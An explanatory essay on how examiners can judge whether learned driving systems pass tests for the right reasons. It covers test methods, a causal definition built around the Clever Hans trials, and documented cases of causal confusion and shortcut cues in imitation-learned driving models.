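# Whether a passing test reflects the right reasons: explainability and confidence in learned driving behaviour

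## How driving systems learn to drive and how they are tested

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, with no human watching the road. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, programs that engineers train on recorded or simulated driving instead of writing a rule for each situation. Testing a vehicle before it carries the public shows what it did, but why it did it is harder to establish. In *AI in self-driving vehicles*, a presentation dated 12 March 2024, Michael Braisher, an official at the UK Department for Transport, listed this problem among the challenges for vehicle approval, asking how regulators can "have confidence that the outcome of a test was for the right reason".

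Hardly anyone needs to ask whether brakes or headlamps pass their tests for the right reasons. A brake test measures stopping distance, which is what the rule is meant to limit. Engineers also know that brakes work by pressing pads against a disc, so that friction slows the wheel. Because this mechanism is the same on the test track and on the road, they can work out where it will weaken, for example on a long descent that overheats the discs. A headlamp test likewise measures the light a driver needs, at fixed points.

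A learned driving system comes with no such account of its mechanism. The examiner observes it in a limited number of situations and has to judge how it will behave in all the others, including events that, as Braisher noted, its developers may never have considered. Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian at a crossing. If it stopped because of the pedestrian, it will probably stop for the next one too. If it only learned to slow down at painted stripes, it will pass the same test but fail where the paint has worn away. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that, like the stripes, accompanies the correct action but isn't what makes it correct.

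### The modular chain and the end-to-end model

How much an examiner can learn about why a car stopped depends first on the system's design. The older design splits driving into stages. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

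Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox (2026) describes a current system of this kind, with localisation (working out where the car is) as a fifth function. The system also has an independent collision check, with its own perception, that can intervene against the planned path. According to The Robot Report, Zoox's prediction stage looks about eight seconds ahead, recalculates every tenth of a second and sends the planner a set of weighted forecasts. Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, also favours separate layers for perception, decision-making and planning, and argues in *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* that such an architecture fits regulatory requirements more naturally.

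An examiner of a modular system can read those hand-overs. After the stop at the crossing, the log shows whether perception had listed a pedestrian and where prediction expected her to go. If perception had not listed her, the car stopped by luck and not because it had detected her. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts being able to trace a fault easily to its module among the design's main advantages. The design also has drawbacks. Errors pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path, and a detector that passes on only a box and a label drops context the planner may need.

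A pedestrian's appearance in the log also does not prove that the planner acted on her. Perception is usually a neural network itself, so it may also be unclear what in its input led it to report her.

Engineers train an end-to-end model as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Kapse describes an early example, the 1989 road-following network ALVINN, which took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units and output a steering direction. The best-known developers of such models today are Tesla and the London company Wayve, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE, *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026). The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* also reports that Tesla has launched driverless Cybercabs for paying customers in Austin, and Lambert (2026),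 in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, reports a production agreement to bring Wayve's software to Mercedes models within two years.

Here the examiner can see the sensor data going in and the path coming out, but nobody has assigned meanings to the many numbers in between. Wayve's system also produces a safety map of the traffic around the car, which an examiner can inspect. Even so, Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan plans to put the system in a van by March 2028.

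Many systems fall between these two descriptions. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues note that many influential end-to-end models keep readable parts inside, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. These models are end-to-end because training tunes every part for the final plan. Waymo's robotaxis are the most important case. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo explained that training signals run back through its whole model, which also outputs objects and road elements that engineers can inspect. Understanding AI concluded from that account that *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

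Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end designs and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer can block a dangerous path, but it doesn't show why the model proposed a safe one, which is what Braisher wanted to know. The inspectable objects help more, but only partly, because the components of Waymo's model also exchange learned embeddings (long lists of unlabelled numbers), and a decision may rest on those. Guan and colleagues point out more generally that when a unified model drives well, it may be unclear which component is responsible.

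None of this shows which design is safer. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, declined to rank them in a TimesLIVE report that compared the two. The design determines what an examiner can inspect, which is a separate matter from how often the car crashes.

### What the training rewards

Training adjusts a network to improve a score. Training methods differ in what the score measures, but in their ordinary form none of them measures which cue the network used.

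**Imitation learning** trains a model to reproduce what a driver did in recorded situations. The driver is usually human, though it can be a program. In Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a rule-based expert drove through eight towns and 14 kinds of weather in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The researchers threw out every route on which the expert broke a rule or got stuck, and kept 1.8 million frames. Their model put out waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, and training reduced the gap between these and the expert's. In simplified form the quantity to minimise is

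L = Σₜ |ŵₜ − wₜ|

where ŵₜ is the model's waypoint at step t and wₜ the expert's. The expert's reason for stopping appears nowhere in the sum. Imagine that in every training frame with a red light there is also a queue of stationary cars. A model that stops for the light and a model that stops for the queue then have the same loss, and more frames of the same sort will not separate them.

**Reinforcement learning** lets the model act, usually in simulation, and shifts it towards actions that earn a higher total reward. According to Kapse, typical reward functions give credit for progress towards the goal and penalise collisions. Waymo trains its driver this way in a simulator, alongside an automated "Critic" that judges the quality of the driving. Reinforcement learning is better than imitation at correcting a model that acts for the wrong reasons, because the model's reward depends on its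 own actions. A model that stops only for queues will run a red light on an empty road and lose reward. This only works if the simulator includes red lights on empty roads. If red lights and queues always occur together, stopping for either earns the same reward, just as it gives the same imitation loss. Guan and colleagues add that training on rewards may overfit to the thresholds of the metric.

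**Vision-language-action models** take in images and text and produce driving actions, often with written reasoning. One example is NVIDIA's 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of an industry event, the model can explain its decisions in words, and engineers compress it to about two billion parameters for use in a car. The compressed model runs beside a conventional system, and an arbitration layer chooses between their paths.

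Besides learning to drive, such models are trained to answer questions about the scene correctly, produce commentary that resembles a reference text, and sometimes make their words agree with their actions. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) presents language as a remedy for the opacity of earlier models, which offered no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. However, a model can score well on both its explanation and its path even if the explanation doesn't name what produced the path. Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the known risks.

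Training objectives have moved closer to driving quality over time. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a shift from accurate perception towards consistency with planning and safety. This makes sense if the aim is a better driver, but it gives less weight to a modest check, because rewarding accurate perception at least requires the network to detect pedestrians. Many end-to-end models still keep this check by including perception as an auxiliary task during training.

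### Simulation, tracks and roads

If training does not select for the right cue, tests have to check whether the model uses it. A test result holds only for certain conditions. Developers state these as an operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances they designed the system for. Developers of a robotaxi meant for dry city streets, for example, do not have to show that it can drive on a snowy motorway.

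Developers test driving software in several settings. Zoox runs invented scenarios in simulation, using a search procedure to look for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, and weights the results by how often its fleet encounters those conditions. It also replays recordings from its fleet through new software. Staff use a closed course to repeatedly stage scenes that are hard to simulate faithfully and rare in the recordings. Finally, the software drives on public roads with human monitors on board before the company clears it to drive without them.

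On public roads, an examiner sees real scenes but cannot choose them. A test track lets the examiner choose scenes, but only a few at a time. Simulation removes both limits, and Waymo (2026) says that its generated worlds can include a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. However, a network may respond to a difference between rendered and real pedestrians that no human viewer notices, in which case a pass in simulation may not carry over to real roads. Braisher expected approval to rely on extensive virtual testing and noted that the virtual tests themselves need validation.

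Open-loop testing compares a model's plan with a recording. A common score is the average displacement error,

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

the mean distance over T time steps between the planned positions p̂ₜ and the positions pₜ that the recorded driver reached. It is cheap and repeatable. But nothing the model plans has any effect, so a small steering error costs a few centimetres and the next frame puts the car back where the human had it. The score also penalises good alternatives: if the recorded driver took a gap in traffic and the model would have waited, waiting counts as error. And a model can predict much of the recorded path from the car's own current speed, with little use of its cameras.

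Closed-loop testing lets the model's actions change what happens next. A steering error carries the car towards the kerb, into a view that careful drivers rarely recorded, and the test shows whether it recovers. Some benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, as Guan and colleagues describe it, scores plans for safety and progress on real sensor recordings, while the other road users move as recorded. Waymo considers replayed traffic insufficient because it does not react to what the car does.

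Closed-loop results are the better evidence of driving skill, but they are limited evidence that a system drives for the right reasons. A car that brakes because it detects painted stripes will also brake in closed-loop simulation, as long as every simulated crossing has stripes.

A pass criterion is a condition on what happened during the run. For the crossing, it might require the car to touch nobody, stay at least a set distance from the pedestrian, and stop before the line. Benchmarks often combine such conditions into one score. CARLA's driving score, which Li and colleagues used, multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every collision or ignored signal. A car that completes 90 per cent of its route with a factor of 0.7 scores 63 out of 100.

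Zoox bases its criteria on comparisons with human drivers. Its robotaxi must do at least as well as a nominal human driver in a collection of rare collision-avoidance scenes, and the system's overall estimated miles per collision, injury and death must reach a target. These criteria measure only the car's motion and its consequences, so a car that stops for a pedestrian gets the same result as one that stops for the crosswalk stripes if their speed over time and distance from the pedestrian are the same.

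### Approval before sale and certification by the maker

Countries differ in who must be convinced by such results. Under type approval, a public authority examines a type of vehicle and approves it before the maker may sell it. For automated vehicles, the aim is to ensure safety before deployment, according to DWF's law firm briefing *Clearing the road ahead* (2026). Under a UK Government policy paper on the bill that became the Automated Vehicles Act, these vehicles undergo detailed technical assessment as part of type approval, with the ambition that they be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The paper names UN Regulation 157 as the first international step, and Regulation No. 185 has followed. Britain adds a further stage, authorisation, which the Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* treats separately from type approval.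 Braisher's question matters most in this arrangement because the authority must decide from a limited set of tests, before the vehicle type has a record on public roads.

Under the American system of self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Manufacturers need permission in advance when a design departs from the standards. eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design* (2026) reports that Zoox needs a federal exemption for commercial service because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals.

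The public depends largely on a company's own evidence that its driving software is safe. Zoox has published its safety case, a structured argument from claims and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that publication does not prove safety, since the framework reflects the company's own methodology. Corrections can also come after the software is already in use. In July 2026 Zoox filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) because software in its vehicles might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes.

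## What it means to act for the right reason

An examiner who wants to know whether a car acted for the right reason first needs a definition of one. Take a car driving towards a marked crossing on a road with two lanes in its direction. A pedestrian steps out, a car in the next lane slows down, and the test car brakes and stops short of the crossing. That is the correct action, and at least four things could have caused it:

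- **The pedestrian.**
- **The neighbouring car.** The system may have learned to slow down whenever the traffic beside it does.
- **The painted crossing.** It may slow at stripes whether or not anybody is on them.
- **Its own earlier deceleration.** The car had already begun to slow, perhaps for a bend, and in recorded driving a car that is slowing usually keeps slowing for the next moment too.

The pedestrian is the only right reason to stop here. In ordinary traffic the four tend to occur together, because people cross at crossings and other drivers brake for them. To separate them, the examiner has to change one and keep the other three the same.

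### Pfungst's trials with Clever Hans

The best-known example of this method involves Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and appeared to add, read and tell the date. In September 1904 a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, by Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst, describes the later trials.

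Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans cards with numerals on them, 98 per cent of 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8 per cent of 49 were right if nobody present knew it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the result. A horse that could add would have done equally well whether or not the questioner knew the sum.

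Pfungst then used large blinders to show that Hans relied on sight. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the trials in which he could still see the questioner and in 6 per cent of those in which he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number. To confirm that this movement was the cue, he produced it himself. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. About 26 more trials of this kind gave similar results.

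Von Osten at first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72 per cent of those correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials in which he could not see the questioner, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse needed no visual cue. A tester could make the same mistake with a car by deleting a pedestrian from a simulated scene but leaving her shadow on the road.

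### A definition in two conditions

Pfungst's method leads to a definition. R stands for the features of a situation that make an action correct, which at the crossing means whether a pedestrian is stepping into the car's path. U stands for the features that don't affect which action is correct, which here are the neighbouring car, the stripes and the earlier braking. In a given situation, these features take the values r and u, and A(r, u) is what the system does. The notation do(R = r′), from the study of causation, means that an experimenter sets R to a new value r′ instead of waiting for a situation in which it has that value. S is a stated range of situations, such as urban crossings in daylight at up to 50 km/h.

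A correct action is done for the right reason if two conditions hold throughout S:

**Sensitivity:** A(do(R = r′), u) ≠ A(r, u), for every change from r to r′ that makes a different action correct.

**Invariance:** A(r, do(U = u′)) = A(r, u), for every alternative value u′.

If the examiner removes the pedestrian and leaves everything else, including the neighbouring car's braking, the test car should drive on. If the examiner puts the pedestrian back and removes the neighbouring car or the stripes, the test car should still stop. A car that stops for stripes fails both tests. Hans failed both too, because the number he tapped depended on when the questioner's head moved, whatever the sum was.

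No two stops are identical to the centimetre, so "the same action" in the conditions has to mean the same within a tolerance. A should be the decision to stop rather than how hard the car brakes, which properly depends on its speed. If a system's output varies from run to run, A becomes the probability of stopping. The division between R and U depends on the situation. If the pedestrian were still waiting on the pavement, the stripes might determine who has priority, in which case they would belong in R.

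### The phrase in machine learning

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) defined the phrase for machine learning. They called a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. One of their examples was a medical model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because the asthma patients in the data had done well after hospitals gave them better care.

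They also constructed an example by adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in the test. On the same digits without squares, it had scored 98 per cent in training and 96 per cent in the test, so the model that relied on the squares looked slightly better until the shade no longer depended on the digit.

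Their remedy was to add a penalty to the training loss, which in outline is

λ Σₙ Σ_d ( M_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk )²

Here x_nd is pixel d of image n, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to digit k for that image. M_nd is 1 where an expert has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Training with the penalty therefore pushes the model towards invariance to changes in the marked pixels, at least small ones. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level the network reached without the squares.

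Ross and colleagues did not also reward sensitivity to relevant pixels, because when a model is confident, a slight change to such a pixel may rightly have almost no effect, and a small derivative there does not indicate a fault. Their penalty also requires someone to know in advance which cue is misleading. When nobody does, they trained a series of models, each discouraged from using the features that earlier ones had relied on, and left an expert to choose among them. On the digits, the second model relied little enough on the squares to recover normal accuracy.

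### How it differs from accuracy, robustness and explainability

Accuracy is the share of situations in which a system acts correctly. It can be high even when the system acts for the wrong reason, as with the car that brakes for stripes. Robustness means that performance holds up under disturbances such as rain or sensor noise. This is close to invariance, but a car that never moves is invariant to everything, so invariance is of little use without sensitivity.

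The main practical benefit of having the right reason is generalisation, which means behaving correctly in situations the system has not met before. But a system can also generalise without the right reason. The car that stops for stripes will do well in any new city where the crossings are painted the same way and have people on them. Having the right reason also does not guarantee that a system will generalise to every situation, because the two conditions hold only over S. For example, a car may stop because of the pedestrian by day but fail to detect her at night.

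Transparency and explainability are about what people can find out. A one-line program that stops the car at any stripes is completely transparent, and the explanation "it stopped because of the stripes" is true, but the car still stopped for the wrong reason. A network that nobody can interpret might stop because of the pedestrian every time. Faithful explanations help an examiner discover the reason, but they don't make it a good one.

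### Hard cases

Suppose a parked van hides the pedestrian, and the only sign of her is that the neighbouring car is slowing. A careful driver would slow too. If the examiner removed the hidden pedestrian but kept the neighbour's braking, the test car would still slow, and so would seem to fail on sensitivity. But the examiner was wrong to put the hidden pedestrian into R. Drivers can respond only to what they have some sign of, so R has to consist of the evidence available from the car, and here the best evidence is the neighbour's braking. When the whole crossing is in plain view and empty, the same braking is much weaker evidence, and stopping dead for it would usually be a mistake. A system that always copies its neighbour would behave correctly only when the van blocks the view, so an examiner needs both scenes to detect it. The two conditions don't determine which cues count as good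 evidence in which views, so someone has to decide that from knowledge of driving.

Two sufficient cues may also be present at once. If the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, removing the pedestrian should change nothing, because the car must still stop. Sensitivity therefore covers only changes that make a different action correct. The examiner has to turn the light green to learn whether the car responds to pedestrians. Ross and colleagues built a small version of this problem. Every image in one class had four corner pixels of the same colour and three top-middle pixels of different colours, and no image in the other class had either feature. A network could sort the images perfectly by either rule, and theirs learned the corner rule each time they retrained it. When they penalised use of the corners, it switched to the other rule, with a wide range in between where it used a mixture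 of both. A driving system may mix cues in the same way, so removing one of them might only delay the braking.

A system can also respond to the right cue in the wrong way. Suppose the car detects the pedestrian and accelerates to pass in front of her. It would have driven on normally without her, and nothing else in the scene affects what it does, so it meets both conditions. This does not count as a success, because the definition covers only correct actions. The distinction still matters to the engineers, because they would need to fix how the car chooses its action but not how it detects pedestrians.

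Finally, the car may act correctly after a misperception. If it mistakes a face on a poster for a pedestrian and stops just as a real pedestrian it has missed steps out, it has stopped correctly by luck. The test exposes this, because the car still stops when the examiner removes the real pedestrian. A car that mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist is harder to judge. It stops when she is there and drives on when she isn't, so it meets both conditions at this crossing. It might not meet them in a wider range of situations, since cyclists move faster than people on foot and a car that expects her to clear the lane sooner may set off too early.

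### Tracking human reasons

In the literature on meaningful human control, "reasons" refers instead to the reasons of the people behind or around the machine. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for humans to remain in control of, and responsible for, a machine that acts on its own. The account starts from autonomous weapons and extends to self-driving cars. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that people can follow any outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

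A car that stops because of the pedestrian satisfies the part of tracking that concerns facts, but it can still fail the part that concerns people's aims. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes an example from the philosopher Mecacci, in which a car yields to each pedestrian as it should but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. There is also a dispute about whose reasons count. If everybody has a reason to avoid injury, a car's response to that reason does not show whose control the car is under. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that responsibility and control may be spread across government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver.

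Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft (2025) tried to measure tracking in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. They considered a car behind a slow cyclist on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking, and scored each possible path by how well it served a policymaker who wants the car to obey lane rules, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car close behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, though other weights changed the ranking. Like ordinary pass criteria, the score depends only on how the car and other road users move, so it can't answer Braisher's question.

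Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) came closer in *CARE-Drive* by systematically varying the circumstances and recording how the decision changed. They gave general-purpose vision-language models a simulated image of the same kind of scene, with a written description, and asked whether to overtake. Without further guidance, none of the three models ever overtook. When given a list of 13 human considerations and told to reason in steps, the largest model, GPT-4.1, overtook in all 30 runs on a clear road, as most of the experts consulted had recommended.

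The researchers then added an oncoming car, varied five factors, and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows each factor's effect on the odds of overtaking (the chance of overtaking divided by the chance of staying behind).

| Change | Odds of overtaking multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Time to collision with the oncoming car raised from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | 20.4 |
| A vehicle waiting behind | 3.8 |
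| A passenger in a hurry | 0.42 |
| Longer time spent behind the cyclist | 0.95 (not statistically significant) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 |

The model responded to the oncoming car as sensitivity requires, but its response to the hurried passenger went in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. The last result is the most awkward, because the length of an explanation has no bearing on whether it is safe to overtake, yet it had a very large effect. Suryana and colleagues attribute this to the model having less room to reason, which is plausible, but it is still a failure of invariance. They read their results overall as evidence that the model responds to reasons, but the evidence is mixed when judged by the two conditions. The results also come from a language model choosing between two options, with most of the changes supplied as text, and a complete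 driving system might behave differently.

Responsibility is harder to test from outside. In the dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concluded from simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

### Whether a machine must understand its reasons

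The definition arguably requires only causes, so it can apply to a car even if, as some readers will object, a car has no reasons. Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, the consideration that moves an agent to act. A pedestrian in the road is a normative reason to stop, whoever or whatever is driving. Saying that the car stopped for the right reason then means only that its stopping depended on the pedestrian being there. Pfungst worked out what Hans was responding to without a theory of what the horse understood, and an examiner can do the same with a car.

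The other answer is that to act for a reason, an agent has to grasp why the fact it responds to matters, in this case that a person could be hurt. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but hardly anyone would say that it has a reason to ring. The disagreement has practical consequences. A driver who knows why pedestrians matter will also stop for someone who is crawling or wearing a carnival costume, even if the driver has never seen this before. If a system only meets the two conditions over a stated range, there is no such assurance about what it will do outside that range.

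Defenders of the causal reading can reply that costumes and crawling people are more situations, which an examiner can add to S and test. That seems right for an approval that covers only a stated range, and such an approval needs no claim about understanding. Understanding would matter if a developer cited it as a reason to trust the car beyond that range. The developer would then need evidence of understanding from the car's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes or from inside the network.

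## Learned drivers that relied on the wrong cue

Several driving models did well on recordings but drove badly, apparently because they relied on the wrong cue. Most documented cases come from imitation learning, and many involve causal confusion, in which the model treats something that accompanies or results from the driver's action as the cause of that action.

### How imitation leads to causal confusion

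*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two models learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both models fit the recordings closely, but only model B drives well on the road, because model A has learned to brake when the light is on.

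The light predicts braking because braking lasts longer than one video frame. A pedestrian causes the driver to brake, and the braking turns on the light. A moment later, the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there, and the light is now on. The light does not cause the driver to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and also activates the light.

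Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds in every twenty, and the camera records ten frames a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" misses the first frame of each braking episode, when the light is still off, and brakes for one frame too long at the end. It is wrong in 2 frames out of 200, so it is 99 per cent accurate on the recordings. In those recordings, the human driver started braking and so turned the light on. A car that follows the rule on the road never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car starts braking.

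Extra input can make a driver worse in this way. On held-out recordings of the same human driver, the light still predicts braking very well, so model A passes that check. Once the model drives, its own actions determine what it observes next, and the light no longer accompanies the need to brake, though the pedestrian still does. Model A fails both conditions for acting for the right reason because it responds to the light and not to the pedestrian.

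The dashboard story is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues recreated the problem in five simple tasks. They displayed a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen in three Atari games and added the previous action to the inputs in two simulated control tasks. All the models predicted the expert's actions in held-out data almost perfectly. But when the models had to act, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the model with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than the model without it, but scored lower when it played.

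For evidence closer to driving, they cite 2019 results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two models with the same architecture in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them the car's past path.

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
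| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the recorded driver better but drove worse. We would expect this pattern from causal confusion, although the collision counts varied widely and the comparison doesn't show which cue the model used.

De Haan and colleagues could not identify the causes of an expert's actions from statistics on the recordings alone in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get out of a valley. They measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.707 and 0.377 bits, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.654, more than one of the true causes. When they took the previous moment into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action already determine nearly everything about the current moment.

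They therefore relied on experiments. They trained a single network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off,

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is the list of inputs and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep. They then ran the network with different choices of G and kept the choice that earned the most reward. On both control tasks this found the true causes within tens of trial runs. The method needs inputs that correspond to separate features of the scene, and it did worse when the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs together. They had not tried it on realistic driving.

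### Past motion and the stopped car

Engineers at Waymo had met the problem a year earlier. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on about 60 days of real driving. The network's input was a drawn view from above rather than camera images. It showed the road, the traffic lights, other road users as boxes, and the car's positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of points.

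In a recording, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign has usually begun to slow down, and the trail of its past positions shows this. A network can therefore predict the stop from the trail without using the sign. Bansal and colleagues warned that such a network might never stop for a stop sign when it drove by itself, because no human driver would have started braking first. They removed the trail from half of the training examples so that the network had to use other cues to predict what the driver did next.

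They also checked the result directly in simulation, running the final model through 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign, and another 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping everything else the same. It behaved correctly in all of them. This is good evidence that the model responds to signs and vehicles, though only over a small range of scenes. It doesn't show how much the missing trails contributed, because all five models they compared had been trained that way.

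In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a related failure, which they called the inertia problem, in the CARLA simulator. While a car waits at a red light, the correct action in nearly every frame is to stay still. A model that receives the car's speed as input can learn from this that a stationary car should remain stationary. It stops for the light and then fails to move off when the light turns green.

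The researchers counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stayed still and did not try to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a rule-based expert, and the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data. Most of their best results came from models trained on only 10 hours. The extra hours contained many more examples of ordinary driving but too few of the unusual moments that would have helped the models distinguish the right cue from the wrong one.

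The researchers trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. They could not simply remove the speed input, because the model needs it to decide how hard to accelerate or brake. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful episodes rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but hardly changed in regular traffic, from 54 to 56 per cent. Some cars still failed to restart. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a cruder remedy, speeding the car up to overcome inertia, can cause collisions.

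Codevilla and colleagues also reported that their models reacted better to other vehicles whose type and colour were common in the training data, although a car's colour has nothing to do with whether to brake for it. Two models that differed only in the random seed used for training drove differently. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it. An examiner who tests one trained network may therefore learn little about another that the same developer trained on the same data.

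### Benchmarks that rewarded shortcuts

Open-loop tests can miss these errors and even give better scores to the models that make them. Bansal and colleagues found that, on 10,000 recorded examples, a plainer imitator planned positions closer to the human driver's than their final model did. In closed-loop simulation, however, the final model recovered in all 20 scenarios that started with the car out of position on a curve, while the imitator recovered in none.

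The same weakness affected nuScenes, a set of recorded drives that became a standard test for end-to-end models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that models given the car's own status, such as its speed, planned mainly from that and made too little use of their camera images. They blamed the simplicity of the scenes and the choice of metrics, and proposed an additional metric for whether the planned path stays on the road.

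A small calculation shows how such a shortcut can score well. Suppose the driver holds a steady speed in nine of ten recorded scenes, and in the tenth brakes at 2 metres per second squared for a pedestrian. A rule that always continues at the current speed would hit the pedestrian, but it makes no error in the other nine scenes. In the tenth, it is 1, 4 and 9 metres too far ahead after one, two and three seconds, an average of 4.67 metres. Averaged over all ten scenes, the error is 0.47 metres. That would be a respectable result on nuScenes, where the models compared in *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) average between 0.34 and 1.03 metres.

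A learned driver can also rely on navigation inputs instead of perception. Li and colleagues at Baidu built a CARLA model that learned from a rule-based expert and received both target points and a detailed route. The target points mark where the car should go and may be hundreds of metres apart. The route has a point every metre along the lane, which traces the shape of the road closely enough for a model to follow a bend without detecting the lane markings.

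The Baidu researchers set one input at a time to zero and recorded the driving score on 32 short routes:

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Previous speed | 93.9 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Fused camera and lidar features | 51.7 |
| Traffic-light states | 49.7 |
| Target points | 32.6 |
| Detailed route | 20.6 |

Removing the route lowered the car's score more than removing the sensor features did. This is only limited evidence that the car relied on the wrong cue, because a human without directions would not reach the destination either, and the score depends partly on how much of the route the car completes. Stronger evidence comes from a further test in which the researchers altered the route and the target points together. The car followed them even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road, although the road edge should have changed its behaviour.

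Other behaviours of the same model depended on better cues. It braked before the stop line when the researchers changed a green light to red, and it still avoided obstacles when they fed it a false speed of 10 metres per second. Because one network can use the right cue for stopping but the wrong one for steering, an examiner has to check each behaviour separately.

Removing the separate list of obstacles lowered the score only slightly, to 94.9. The model may still have been responding to obstacles, because the sensor features also included information about them and either source alone may have been enough.

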